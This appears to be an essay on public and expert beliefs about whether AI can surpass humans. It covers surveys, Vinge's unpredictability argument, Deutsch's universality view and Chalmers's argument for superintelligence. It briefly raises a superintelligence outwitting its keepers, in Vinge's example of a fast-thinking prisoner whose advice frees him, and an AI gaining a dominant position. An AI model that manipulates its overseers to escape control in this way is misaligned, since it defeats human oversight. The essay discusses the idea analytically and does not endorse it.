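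These participants already knew that the virus existed and was spreading, so they didn't have to decide whether something was possible. Researchers could easily adapt the method to AI. They could tell all participants how quickly AI performance on some task had been doubling, ask half of them to project it step by step, and then ask everyone whether machines will ever surpass people.

But better arithmetic might not be enough. In Meikle and Bonner's work, as the University of Kansas describes it, participants resisted conclusions that followed from growth rates they had chosen themselves. Meikle attributes this to motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusion one would prefer. He compares it to a healthy person who hears that the lifetime risk of cancer is 40% and decides that her own is about 20%. Motivated reasoning may well explain some disbelief, but it can't fully explain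 public opinion, since more than half of the Americans in the October 2025 poll called it likely that AI would destroy humanity.

Perhaps using an AI system is more persuasive than reading about one. In *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind* (pilyoung), a developmental psychologist summarises an experiment in which participants questioned what was unique about the human mind after exposure to ChatGPT. They doubted the uniqueness of what the mind can feel as well as what it can do. This is a second-hand report, and it concerns beliefs about people more than about what machines will eventually do.

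### Work that seems to need feelings

Some people may doubt that AI will ever match us because they think certain work requires feelings, which they don't expect a machine to have. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They defined subjective experience as having a first-person point of view on the world, with perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain. Respondents said which of thirteen tasks an AI would need subjective experience to do at least as well as a skilled human. About 417 members of the public and 283 researchers answered for each task.

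| Task | Public: needs subjective experience | AI researchers: needs subjective experience |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 68% | 43% |
| Act as a fair judge | 61% | 33% |
| Write a complex book | 56% | 34% |
| Make a film that resonates | 51% | 30% |
| Compose evocative music | 46% | 27% |
| Act as a teacher | 38% | 23% |
| Develop a scientific theory | 31% | 25% |
| Write a bestseller | 26% | 16% |
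| Accumulate vast wealth | 20% | 10% |

For each of the thirteen tasks, the public was more likely than the researchers to think subjective experience was necessary. The gap was widest for the judge, at 28 points. There was no task for which a majority of the researchers thought it was necessary.

People seem to think a machine is more likely to need feelings to create something deep than to create something that sells. More than twice as many thought feelings were necessary for a complex book as for a bestseller, and 46% thought they were necessary for evocative music, compared with 24% for a top 40 song.

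Less than a third of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to develop a scientific theory, only seven percentage points more than among researchers. The results for science were much closer to those for writing a bestseller than to those for working as a therapist. If ordinary people doubt that machines will outdo scientists, a belief that science requires subjective experience probably isn't the main reason.

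The belief that therapy requires subjective experience also does not imply that AI therapists are impossible, unless AI will never have such experience. The median estimate of the chance that it never will was 25% among the public and 10% among researchers, though at least a quarter of the public put the chance at 70% or more.

Some respondents may have considered caring about the patient part of being a good therapist. By that definition, a machine that doesn't care about its patients is not a good therapist, even if they recover just as often as a human therapist's.

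The researchers' answers aren't necessarily correct. Only 6.2% of those invited ended up in the sample, and knowing how to train an AI system doesn't make someone an authority on consciousness. Dreksler and colleagues warn that both groups may understand mental capacities differently from specialists in the science and philosophy of mind.

Earlier psychology research may explain the public's pattern of answers. In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner reported that people judge minds on two separate dimensions, experience (which includes pain, fear and pleasure) and agency (which includes planning, memory and self-control). Their respondents rated a robot as having some agency but almost no experience. People who think of machines this way should find it easier to believe in a superhuman planner than in a superhuman therapist.

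These impressions can change as machines gain new skills. The experiments in *AI-induced dehumanization* found that people attribute a more humanlike mind to machines that have social and emotional skills. A chatbot that sounds sympathetic might therefore weaken the belief that machines can't do emotional work, whether or not it feels anything.

In experiments published in 2019, Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann found that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, such as recommending a romantic partner, than for tasks that seemed objective, such as analysing data. Trust rose when the researchers described a subjective task as more measurable. However, the participants were deciding whose advice to rely on, and a person can refuse an algorithm's dating advice without thinking that a machine could never give good advice.

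People may also underrate work that a machine has already done. In the four experiments in *Defending humankind*, with 1,708 participants in total, people liked the same artwork less, found it less creative and felt less awe when it was labeled as made by AI. The effect was stronger among those who believed that only humans can be creative. People often value a picture partly for the person behind it, so preferring human art isn't in itself a mistake. But if people rate identical work lower when they think a machine made it, better work from machines may do little to change their opinion of what machines can achieve.

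### What counts as human after AI improves

AI researchers often complain that as soon as a machine can do something, people stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed a similar defensiveness when AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was beating the world's best players. Simmons (2023) recounts in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* that conversations kept turning to what AI still couldn't do. Monin also kept hearing that each new success was only mimicry and pattern matching, to which he replies that people learn by imitation too.

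Santoro and Monin listed twenty human attributes. They expected people to see ten as shared with AI, including using logic, using language and remembering things, and the other ten as distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. Respondents rated humans as more capable on all twenty, even doing computations, at which a pocket calculator outperforms any person. The gap was small for the shared attributes.

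In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential various attributes were to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes. Just telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. Santoro and Monin found this effect repeatedly across five studies with a total of 5,111 participants.

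They had also predicted that people would downgrade the attributes that humans share with AI, but readers of the AI article still rated logic and language as highly as before. The experiments therefore only partly support the researchers' complaint, in that people gave more weight to what machines lack.

The question was also about being human, not the limits of machines. A person could conclude that love matters more than logic and still expect machines to become far better than us at logic. The effect might matter more when a pollster asks whether AI will "surpass" humans, because someone who has just decided that humour and friendship are the essence of humanity has a reason to say no.

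Changing the test can be sensible. People once took brilliant chess as a sign of high general intelligence, but Deep Blue played brilliant chess and could do almost nothing else, so it was reasonable to conclude that chess had been a poor test. It would be less reasonable to conclude this about every test a machine passes, including ones nobody criticised beforehand. The experiments don't show which kind of revision people usually make. Santoro and Monin leave open whether people will grow used to advances in AI and stop looking for new distinctions.

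### Familiar examples and the everyday scale

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants made a series of choices and then predicted what generative AI would choose. They tended to expect it to choose as they had. In September 2025 the researchers recruited 300 more people to predict other participants' choices, so that they could compare how people project their preferences onto AI and onto each other. The experiment tested predictions about preferences, not ability, so it is only a guess that people who expect a machine to share their tastes would also expect it to share their limits.

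Films are another source of familiar examples. People judge an event more probable when examples come easily to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Film robots usually have bodies, tempers and enemies, and the hero often outwits them. A viewer might therefore overestimate the chance of a robot war but find it hard to imagine a machine that does better research than any university. This is speculation from a general finding about memory, and it gives no reason to expect that films make people more sceptical overall.

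The best-known argument of this kind concerns the scale on which people rank intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, and later Bostrom, pointed out that in daily life we put the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. The distance between them looks enormous because almost every mind we need to compare falls within it. On a longer scale that also includes a mouse and a chimpanzee, the two are very close together. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI that had slowly surpassed the chimpanzee could then surpass the village idiot and Einstein in quick succession. To people using the everyday scale, it would seem stupid for years and then suddenly brilliant.

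Yudkowsky and Bostrom illustrate this argument with a diagram, but they ran no experiment to test whether people apply the everyday scale to machines or whether the longer scale changes their minds.

The diagram also assumes a unit of intelligence, which nobody has. Einstein and the idiot are close together if the scale measures abilities that humans share and other animals lack, such as fluent language, but very far apart if it measures contributions to physics, where the idiot and the mouse would both score zero. Meikle makes a similar argument from genetics, saying that people share about 99% of their DNA with chimpanzees and that a little extra intelligence put us at the top of the food chain. But a small genetic difference can have very large effects on a brain. The diagram does support a more modest point. The everyday scale is useful for choosing an employee, but it runs from the least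 clever to the cleverest people we know of, and that doesn't mean its ends are the limits of intelligence.

Experience can also mislead people about the pace of change. Meikle imagines a woman from the 1700s who travels back 3,000 years and finds people walking everywhere and heating their homes with fire, as they did in her own time. If she travelled forward only 300 years, she would find jet aircraft and the internet. For most of history, people who expected the future to resemble the past were right. The story illustrates how that expectation can become wrong, but it can't be used to predict when.

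### Reasonable doubt and biased experts

Calling public doubt a bias assumes that it is mistaken, but people have had good reasons to be wary. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The same year, I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the century. Someone who has watched such dates pass has reason to discount the next one, and an accountant whose chatbot has invented tax rules has another reason for doubt.

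A missed deadline is much better evidence about forecasters than about what is possible. Inventors promised flying machines for centuries before anyone built a practical one. The accountant has more direct evidence, but it is about today's chatbot. She would need another reason to think that later ones must have the same faults.

Experts have biases too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists three weaknesses of expert surveys: framing effects, selection bias (the people who answer may differ from those who don't) and anchoring (the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that question wording affected machine learning researchers' forecasts of human-level AI.

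Dreksler and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in their survey. They asked some respondents how likely it was that an AI with subjective experience would exist by certain dates, and asked others by what year the probability would reach a certain level. With the first wording, the median researcher gave a 70% chance by 2100, but with the second, the median date for a 90% chance was also 2100. The public's answers differed even more, with a 60% chance by 2100 under the first wording and a 90% chance by 2075 under the second. This may be partly because the second wording didn't let respondents answer "never".

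Experts also have a stake in their predictions. Executives who predict superintelligence are often raising money to build it, and a researcher's reputation or shares may depend on the same prediction. Self-interest can also make people doubt the prediction, since few want to believe that a machine will soon do their job better than they can.

A better test of experts is whether their forecasts come true. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) cites a long study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. It suggests that technology may be easier to forecast, because progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been fairly regular over long periods, even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for benchmarks related to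 AI research was mostly about right. These forecasters were not a neutral sample, since they had chosen to take part and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their success over a single year is little evidence that their longer forecasts are accurate, but it is some reason not to dismiss them as victims of hype.

Specialists have underestimated machines as well. Meikle quotes a 2013 book on judgment and decision-making that opens by claiming that recognising faces and catching balls are far beyond the most powerful computers. Two years later, an AI system did better than people in an image recognition challenge.

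## What can be predicted about a mind more capable than one's own

Even someone with none of these biases would have trouble picturing a superintelligence. If you could predict a stronger chess player's move in every position, you could make those moves yourself and play at least as well. So a stronger player must make some moves you don't predict. Likewise, if you could list the plans a far more capable mind would come up with, you would already have thought of them yourself.

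Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, ran into this problem in his fiction. He once tried to write a story about something like the first human with amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an essay on the problem, recounts that the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A character can solve in a second a riddle that took the author a month, but can't have a better idea than any the author has had.

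Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) extended the point from characters to the future. Vinge expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because existing models of the world would stop working at that point. He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to notice the problem. They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future" that was much closer.

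A reader of *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through all its calculations on paper. That's true, but the person would then be playing as well as Deep Blue, so the objection doesn't refute the argument. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second without a break would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its work.

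### Predicting the result without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that we can know something about what a smarter agent will do even though we can't predict its exact actions. *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that the car will end up at the airport without knowing which way it will turn at the next junction.

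Suppose Garry Kasparov plays chess against an ordinary grandmaster, and a weak player tries to guess the moves. She can only guess the best move she can see, so in any given position she would guess the same move for either player. Believing that Kasparov is better doesn't change her guesses, but it does change who she expects to win.

The Elo formula puts a number on a belief of this kind without any information about moves. A player with a 400-point rating lead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−1)), or about 0.91 points per game. With an 800-point lead, the expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−2)), or about 0.99. As the gap widens, the weaker player can predict the result more confidently, even though the stronger player's moves become harder to foresee.

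*Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to show that this unpredictability is different from randomness. For every position, a weak chess player writes down how likely she thinks Deep Blue is to make each legal move. If there are 20 legal moves and she has no idea which it will choose, she can give each one 5%. A second machine, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random using her probabilities. On any given turn, she gives the same probabilities for both machines' moves, yet Deep Blue will beat her easily and she will probably beat RandomBlue.

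Now suppose her opponent gives up its queen, a move to which she had assigned 2%. She should take the queen if the opponent is RandomBlue, but if it is Deep Blue, she should worry about what she has missed. Professional Go players faced a similar problem with AlphaGo, whose moves they took for mistakes, according to the Future of Life Institute. AlphaGo did not play perfectly either, but the professionals could not find its errors.

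It is easier to predict the choices of a mind less capable than the predictor. A statistical model in *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* uses a player's Elo rating and a chess computer's evaluations of the available moves to estimate how likely the player is to choose each one. This works for human players because the computer evaluates their options well, but nobody would have such a computer for a machine that had surpassed every other means of evaluating its options.

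### Where the chess analogy fails

We know a chess player's goal, but we can be wrong about other people's. If your friend secretly wanted you to miss your flight, his skill as a driver would make you more likely to miss it. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* saw nothing strange in predicting an outcome without predicting the steps, since a thermostat allows the same thing. If you set it to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on. The comparison is a good one, but the prediction requires knowing the setting and knowing that the heater is powerful enough for the weather. With a superintelligence, we might not know its goal or whether it is capable enough to achieve it.

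The Elo calculation also requires a rating, which comes from games already played. Suppose you know only that a stranger is equally likely to be your equal or to be 800 points stronger. The stranger's expected score is then the average of 0.50 and 0.99, or about 0.75, so you can be much less confident of the result than if you knew the stranger was 800 points stronger. A machine that doesn't exist yet has no results from which to calculate a rating, and there is no rating for action in general.

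How much can be predicted also depends on the domain. A more capable mind can't surprise us at tic-tac-toe. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. Outside games, nobody has a complete list of the actions available. Luck and other people's plans affect the result too, and some things are too chaotic for any mind to forecast far ahead.

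Some prediction is possible even when a mind's goal is unknown. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of finding a giant alien machine. We might have no idea what it was for, but if we saw superconducting cables, we could guess that they carried power efficiently between its parts, because almost any purpose requires energy.

Vinge's critics pressed him on how opaque his wall was. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes how Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea and 13 did. Vinge replied, and Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) then argued about it with him on an email list for two weeks. By then Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Someone else in these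 debates suggested that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson answered in *Re: The Singularity* that there was "a vast region of predictability" between a toy and the incomprehensible.

Hal Finney discussed the common comparison between humans facing a posthuman and insects facing a human. He noted that even insects predict the parts of human behaviour that matter to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, some of which do want to catch them, and lice and cockroaches have thrived by living near people. His point is fair but offers limited comfort, since running from footsteps helps a cockroach avoid being stepped on but doesn't protect it from poisoned bait.

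### A difference of degree or of kind

Vinge thought much speculation about superintelligence was too tame. He called a mind that only thinks faster "weakly" superhuman. Strong superhumanity would involve more than a higher clock speed, though he found it hard to say what. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would produce any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. In 1998 he expected the change to be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, or possibly between a goldfish and a human.

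The physicist David Deutsch thinks there is no such step left to take. He starts from the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, so a supercomputer is faster than an old laptop but can't compute anything the laptop never could. Deutsch believes people are universal in a similar way, because a person could come to understand anything that can be explained, given enough years and the help of paper and computers to extend their memory. On this view, a goldfish can't understand us because it can't handle abstract ideas at all, and anything that can handle them has already taken the only step of this kind.

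History gives this some support. Human brains have changed little in the past few thousand years, yet in that time people have gone from having no writing to having quantum mechanics. If our brains could hold only a fixed stock of ideas, we might have expected to reach its limit by now.

I don't think the computing analogy carries as much weight as it appears to.

An ant's nervous system may also be a universal computer in principle, but nobody can teach an ant algebra. The important difference is how well a mind learns, which seems to vary continuously, even among people. If universality is all or nothing, a line should separate people who could understand quantum mechanics with enough time from those who never could, but nobody has found one. Deutsch's supporters can reply that everyone who has a language is above the line, and that the remaining differences come from interest and time.

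Writing things down also only partly makes up for limited memory. Checking a trillion-step proof at one step a second would take almost 32,000 years. Even with that much time, a person could keep only a few steps in mind at once, and might confirm that each one followed without seeing why the theorem was true. Whether that counts as understanding depends partly on how the word is defined.

No human could give an example of an idea that no human can grasp, so the lack of examples is poor evidence that such ideas don't exist. But Vinge's side can't describe the faculty that humans would lack, and a chimpanzee's failure at algebra doesn't show that there is a subject at which humans would fail in the same way.

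Much of the practical question doesn't depend on who is right. A novice can follow every one of Kasparov's moves when somebody explains them after the game, and will still lose the next game. Vinge made a similar point about speed alone, imagining a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his guards. Each of the guards' days would give him the equivalent of more than 2,700 years to think of helpful advice that would also set him free. The guards might be capable of understanding his whole plan, but they wouldn't understand it in time.

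Deutsch's view is therefore compatible with superintelligence, because a machine can be superintelligent without having thoughts that people could never follow. His view does give people more hope of catching up, if they have the same aids and enough time to use them.

### The god scenario

Some people who take superintelligence seriously make the opposite mistake to the accountant's. They admit that they can't predict what such a machine would do, but end up assuming that it could do anything.

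In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, Wulfsohn (2018) describes his preoccupation with what he calls the god scenario, in which a superintelligent machine arrives suddenly, probably within a few decades, and has complete power over humanity. If asked, he would have put its probability well below 50%, yet his mind kept returning to it. Alternatives such as slow progress or a machine that stayed under human control felt much less real. While watching a funny video of a dog barking at its reflection, he would think about how helpless people might one day be.

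He attributes the attraction partly to a taste for science fiction, a very well-written blog post and the high value he places on intelligence. Research that made him think about other outcomes in detail gradually weakened the attraction, though he still considers the god scenario a real possibility. One man's recollection can't show how common the experience is, but it does show that a vivid picture can dominate someone's thinking even when he knows it is improbable.

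A chess player can be too strong for us to predict how they will win and still be unable to win from some positions. Kasparov, for example, can't checkmate anyone with only a king. AI Impacts makes the general point in the title of a post, "Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience". *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* contrasts writers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who think an AI might rapidly gain a dominant position, with others who expect the world's complexity to limit what any intelligence can foresee. Our inability to picture a superintelligence doesn't settle this disagreement about how much intelligence can achieve.

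### Making the idea concrete

*Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?* asks for a description that falls between saying nothing about superintelligence and treating it as a god. It calls the usual example of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, too narrow, and says it is "laughably unrealistic" to ask a listener to extend that example to every kind of action.

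The post offers the speed of aircraft as a better example. NASA's X-43 flew at 3.27 kilometres a second, and light in air travels about 92,000 times faster, which seems to leave a superior engineer plenty of room for improvement. However, the speed of light is a poor guide to how fast a useful aircraft could go, because anything that flies at about 8 kilometres a second is already fast enough to orbit the Earth. The post's other example, undiscovered security flaws in software, is much stronger, because such flaws certainly exist, people keep finding them, and finding them mostly takes thought.

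Speed is perhaps the easiest advantage to picture. A commenter on the post suggests imagining a large organisation on Earth that controls a robot among very slow aliens, and then imagining being one of the aliens. One of our months feels to them like a thirtieth of a second, so the staff could hold meetings about every twitch of an alien's face and rehearse each reply for weeks.

Copies and breadth are not much harder to imagine. The accountant might picture ten thousand colleagues who all know what she knows, never tire, and can read every client's ledgers on the same evening. She could then imagine that each is also a good tax lawyer, programmer and economist, so none has to wait for a specialist. She has met people with each of these skills, so only the combination is new to her.

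All of these pictures start with abilities that people already have and add more of them. They may leave out nothing essential if Deutsch is right. But if Vinge is right, they describe only the weaker kind of superhuman mind, and the accountant has missed the stronger kind, as a dog would if it imagined a very fast dog.

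## The argument from human existence and gradual improvement

The engineer can't picture a superintelligence any better than the accountant can, but he can argue that one is possible without picturing it. People exist, he might say, and their brains consist of ordinary atoms. He sees no reason why atoms in some other arrangement couldn't think as well as a brain does, then slightly better, then slightly better again. Written out in full, his argument has four premises and a conclusion:

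1. Human brains are physical systems, and they have human-level intelligence.
2. What one physical process does, another can in principle do, including one that people build.
3. People can raise the capability of what they build in steps.
4. Nothing marks the human level as the last step.
5. So AI that surpasses people in general, and not only at chess or long division, is possible.

Premises 1 and 2 make up the existence proof, which extends only to the human level. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the brain to birds, bats and insects, which demonstrated heavier-than-air flight long before people managed it. Birds prove only that flight at a bird's speed is possible. To build a supersonic jet, engineers had to keep improving aircraft without hitting a limit along the way, and premises 3 and 4 claim that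 the same is possible for minds.

Premise 1 would be false if something nonphysical helped to run the brain, but the argument would fail only if nobody could reproduce its effects on the brain. A nonphysical consciousness that merely accompanied the brain's activity would make no difference. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but he thinks the evidence favours a mechanical brain. He sees little evidence for a nonphysical influence that nobody could reproduce, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

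Premise 2 is false if taken literally, since wood can't conduct electricity as copper does. But the argument needs only the narrower claim that cognitive tasks, such as diagnosing an illness or proving a theorem, don't require living cells. That claim would be false if some mental ability depended on a property of brain tissue that no artificial device could have. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can imitate. Chalmers answers that engineers might then build a device that uses the same processes, which would still be artificial, though not a computer in the usual sense.

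Premise 3 would fail if people could copy intelligence but not adjust it. Premise 4 would fail if human brains were already close to the best that physics allows, or if adjusting human-level designs could not produce better ones.

### A proof from all brains together

Premise 1 is harder to accept once one asks which brain it refers to, because no single brain reaches human level at every task. AI Impacts raises the odd possibility that a brain can hold only enough knowledge for one career. A machine that could work in any career would then have to store far more than a brain, and might cost far more to run.

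AI Impacts therefore bases its proof on the whole human population, which can collectively do any task as well as the best person at it. Keeping eight billion people alive is expensive, but AI Impacts counts only the cost of the labour of the person who does each task. For example, the cost of reading a heart trace includes some of a cardiologist's time but not the living expenses of translators. This seems fair, because the owners of an expensive machine could similarly divide its costs among many users.

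Human skills are spread across many specialists. This suggests that a collection of machines could reach human level between them, and AI Impacts likewise defines superhuman AI as a set of systems. Whether one machine could have all those skills is a separate question, though customers might never notice the difference if their requests always reached the right specialist.

People also have bodies, schools and libraries, and some critics think a machine would lack what these provide. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers 26 commentaries on his argument, including one by Francis Heylighen that stresses the body and one by Chris Nunn that stresses culture. He replies that designers could give a machine a robotic body and the company of other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain's surroundings along with the brain. This would take more resources but wouldn't change the argument.

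### Possible, and possible to make

The fact that matter can think does not show that people can deliberately make it think. Some things exist even though nobody could make another on purpose, such as the water that went over Niagara Falls ten minutes ago.

Hash functions in computing are a second example. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. This takes an instant, but with a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to work backwards from the string to a file that produces it. Somebody may already have such a file on their laptop, which would prove that it can exist but wouldn't help anyone make another.

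AI Impacts thinks these difficulties don't apply to intelligence. It gives little explanation, but the examples suggest one. Only one arrangement of water matches Niagara Falls as it was ten minutes ago, and a file that is almost right produces a completely different hash, so someone searching for the right file can't tell when she is close. Minds seem to allow more variation and partial success. Billions of brains work although no two are the same, and a program that translates badly is still useful, and its makers can learn from its mistakes what to fix. If so, gradual improvement matters below the human level as well as above it, because it gives engineers a way to reach that level.

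Parents also make human brains all the time without planning where the neurons go. AI Impacts finds this suggestive, but admits that being able to make more people doesn't necessarily mean we can make other kinds of minds. It adds that AI systems could already recognise images and write human-like language, so it would be somewhat surprising if doing these things at human level required methods so different that nobody could find them. AI Impacts published this in August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT's release, and the point has become stronger since.

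### From AI to AI++

Chalmers splits the route to superintelligence into three stages. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. He qualifies each claim with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a resource shortage or a decision not to build them.

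The step from AI to AI+ is bigger than the names suggest, because it covers the whole upper part of the human range. Chalmers's AI need only match an average person, which is a lower standard than human-level AI in the stricter sense, while his AI+ must surpass the most intelligent person.

To support it, Chalmers introduces the idea of an extendible method. A method for making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. If the first AI comes from such a method, its makers can extend the method and get AI+. This is almost true by definition, so the argument depends on whether the first AI will come from an extendible method.

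Biological reproduction is the standard way to make human-level intelligence, and it isn't obviously extendible. Chalmers notes that couples don't have more intelligent babies by having better sex. They can start the process but can't control how it wires the brain, although genetic engineering might one day give them some control.

Programmers, by contrast, have access to the parts of what they make, and they have improved almost every program ever written. In machine learning, where a system adjusts itself in response to examples or experience, they can change the learning procedure or run it for longer. They can do much the same with artificial evolution, which breeds programs by repeated variation and selection. Chalmers doubted that anyone would reach AI by writing it line by line, but he thought the other two methods might work and that people could probably extend them.

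But the success of software updates doesn't show that improvement continues past any particular point. The accountant could accept that chatbots will get better every year and still expect a machine that learns from people to stop improving once it has learned what they know. A method that is easy to extend up to the human level might be hard to extend further, and no definition can rule that out.

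### Copying a brain

Chalmers gives two arguments that there will be AI in the first place. One relies on brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal workings closely enough to roughly reproduce its owner's behavior. He argues that if the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it, and the emulation will be AI. They could do this without first understanding intelligence, just as someone can photocopy a page in a language she can't read.

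Some critics object that a brain's abilities prove nothing about computers, just as the existence of apple pies doesn't show that a computer with the right software could be an apple pie. They add that a brain is far more complicated than a double pendulum, which is one rod swinging from the end of another. Even a double pendulum can't be simulated exactly for long, because a tiny error in its starting position grows until the predicted swings are completely wrong.

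These critics are right that the existence of brains doesn't by itself imply anything about computers, so the argument needs premise 2 to connect the two. But their examples weaken the argument less than they appear to. People want a pie for what it contains, so a simulated pie can't feed them. People want accurate accounts from an accountant, and those are just as useful if a simulation produces them.

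The simulated pendulum does diverge from the real one, but so would a second real pendulum released from almost the same position. Both would still behave like double pendulums. Similarly, an emulation of the accountant couldn't predict what she will say next Tuesday, but it would only need to do her job as well as she does. The objection would succeed if intelligence depended on details too fine for any simulation to include. People can still think after several cups of coffee and after losing brain cells with age, which suggests that much of the fine detail doesn't matter.

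The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that even a perfect emulation might have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. He also rejects attempts by Penrose and others to prove that no computer could match human thought. If one of those proofs succeeded, it would rule out emulation on an ordinary computer.

A human emulation is a long way off. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, researchers have basic models of nearly all the neurons in a worm and in a fruit fly, which has 140,000. MxSchons' *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) rates 12 landmark simulations. They represent the connections between neurons well, but researchers have done little to check whether the simulations behave like the animals. MxSchons considers a shortage of experimental data the main obstacle,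 more than hardware or algorithms.

Such data are expensive. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, for mapping the connections of a mouse's 70 million neurons. Imaging would cost $200–300 million. Checking the computer's tracing by hand would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so at the same rates the checking alone would cost $9–26 trillion. MxSchons shows the cost of mapping falling from about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 towards $1 by 2030, at which point a human map would cost about $86 billion. Besides this map, a working emulation would require data on how the neurons behave.

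The existence proof only requires that emulation is possible, not that it is cheap or even useful. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. That may well be true, but a working emulation would still be a machine with human-level intelligence, even if nobody wanted to pay for it.

Emulation alone doesn't take the argument past the human level. Chalmers points out that it is not obviously extendible, because beyond a certain point, improving an emulation only makes it a more faithful copy of the same person. He expects emulations to help indirectly, because researchers could experiment on them or modify them, and emulated researchers on fast computers might find an extendible method sooner than we would.

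### Repeating evolution

Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. This argument has a weakness that is easy to miss.

Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In the other, it takes so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10^1000 of them. Either way, anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did. We therefore can't easily infer from our own existence whether the process was easy or almost impossible, just as we can't learn the odds of winning a lottery by interviewing only the winners. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

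The effect leaves the existence proof intact. Even if our ancestors evolved intelligence only through extraordinary luck, human brains would still be physical objects that someone could try to copy. But it weakens the inference that, because evolution produced human intelligence once, doing so must have been fairly easy and engineers can expect to succeed too.

Philosophers disagree about how much this selection effect weakens that inference. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you had been picked at random from everyone who exists. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only one person in a hundred is. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails, with a probability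 of 100/101. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence is itself evidence for there being more people. Tails would produce 100 times as many people as heads, which cancels the evidence from your room number and leaves the chances even.

The self-indication assumption strongly favours the easy path for evolution, because that path would produce far more people in our position. Someone who began undecided between the two possibilities would end up thinking the easy path 10^1000 times as likely. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will distrust such a strong conclusion about biology when it relies on almost no biology. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that we evolved doesn't favour either possibility, so we have to judge between them from the details of evolution.

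Some details of evolutionary history are still informative, because the selection effect guarantees only that intelligence arose once, among our own ancestors. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved memory and tool use separately from us, as have crows and elephants. Getting from worm to crow therefore can't have been extremely difficult, given the worm's nervous system. Shulman notes in a set of slides that human intelligence could still have required great luck, because the final stretch from chimpanzee or crow to human may have been very hard, or the worm's nervous system may have been unusually easy to build on.

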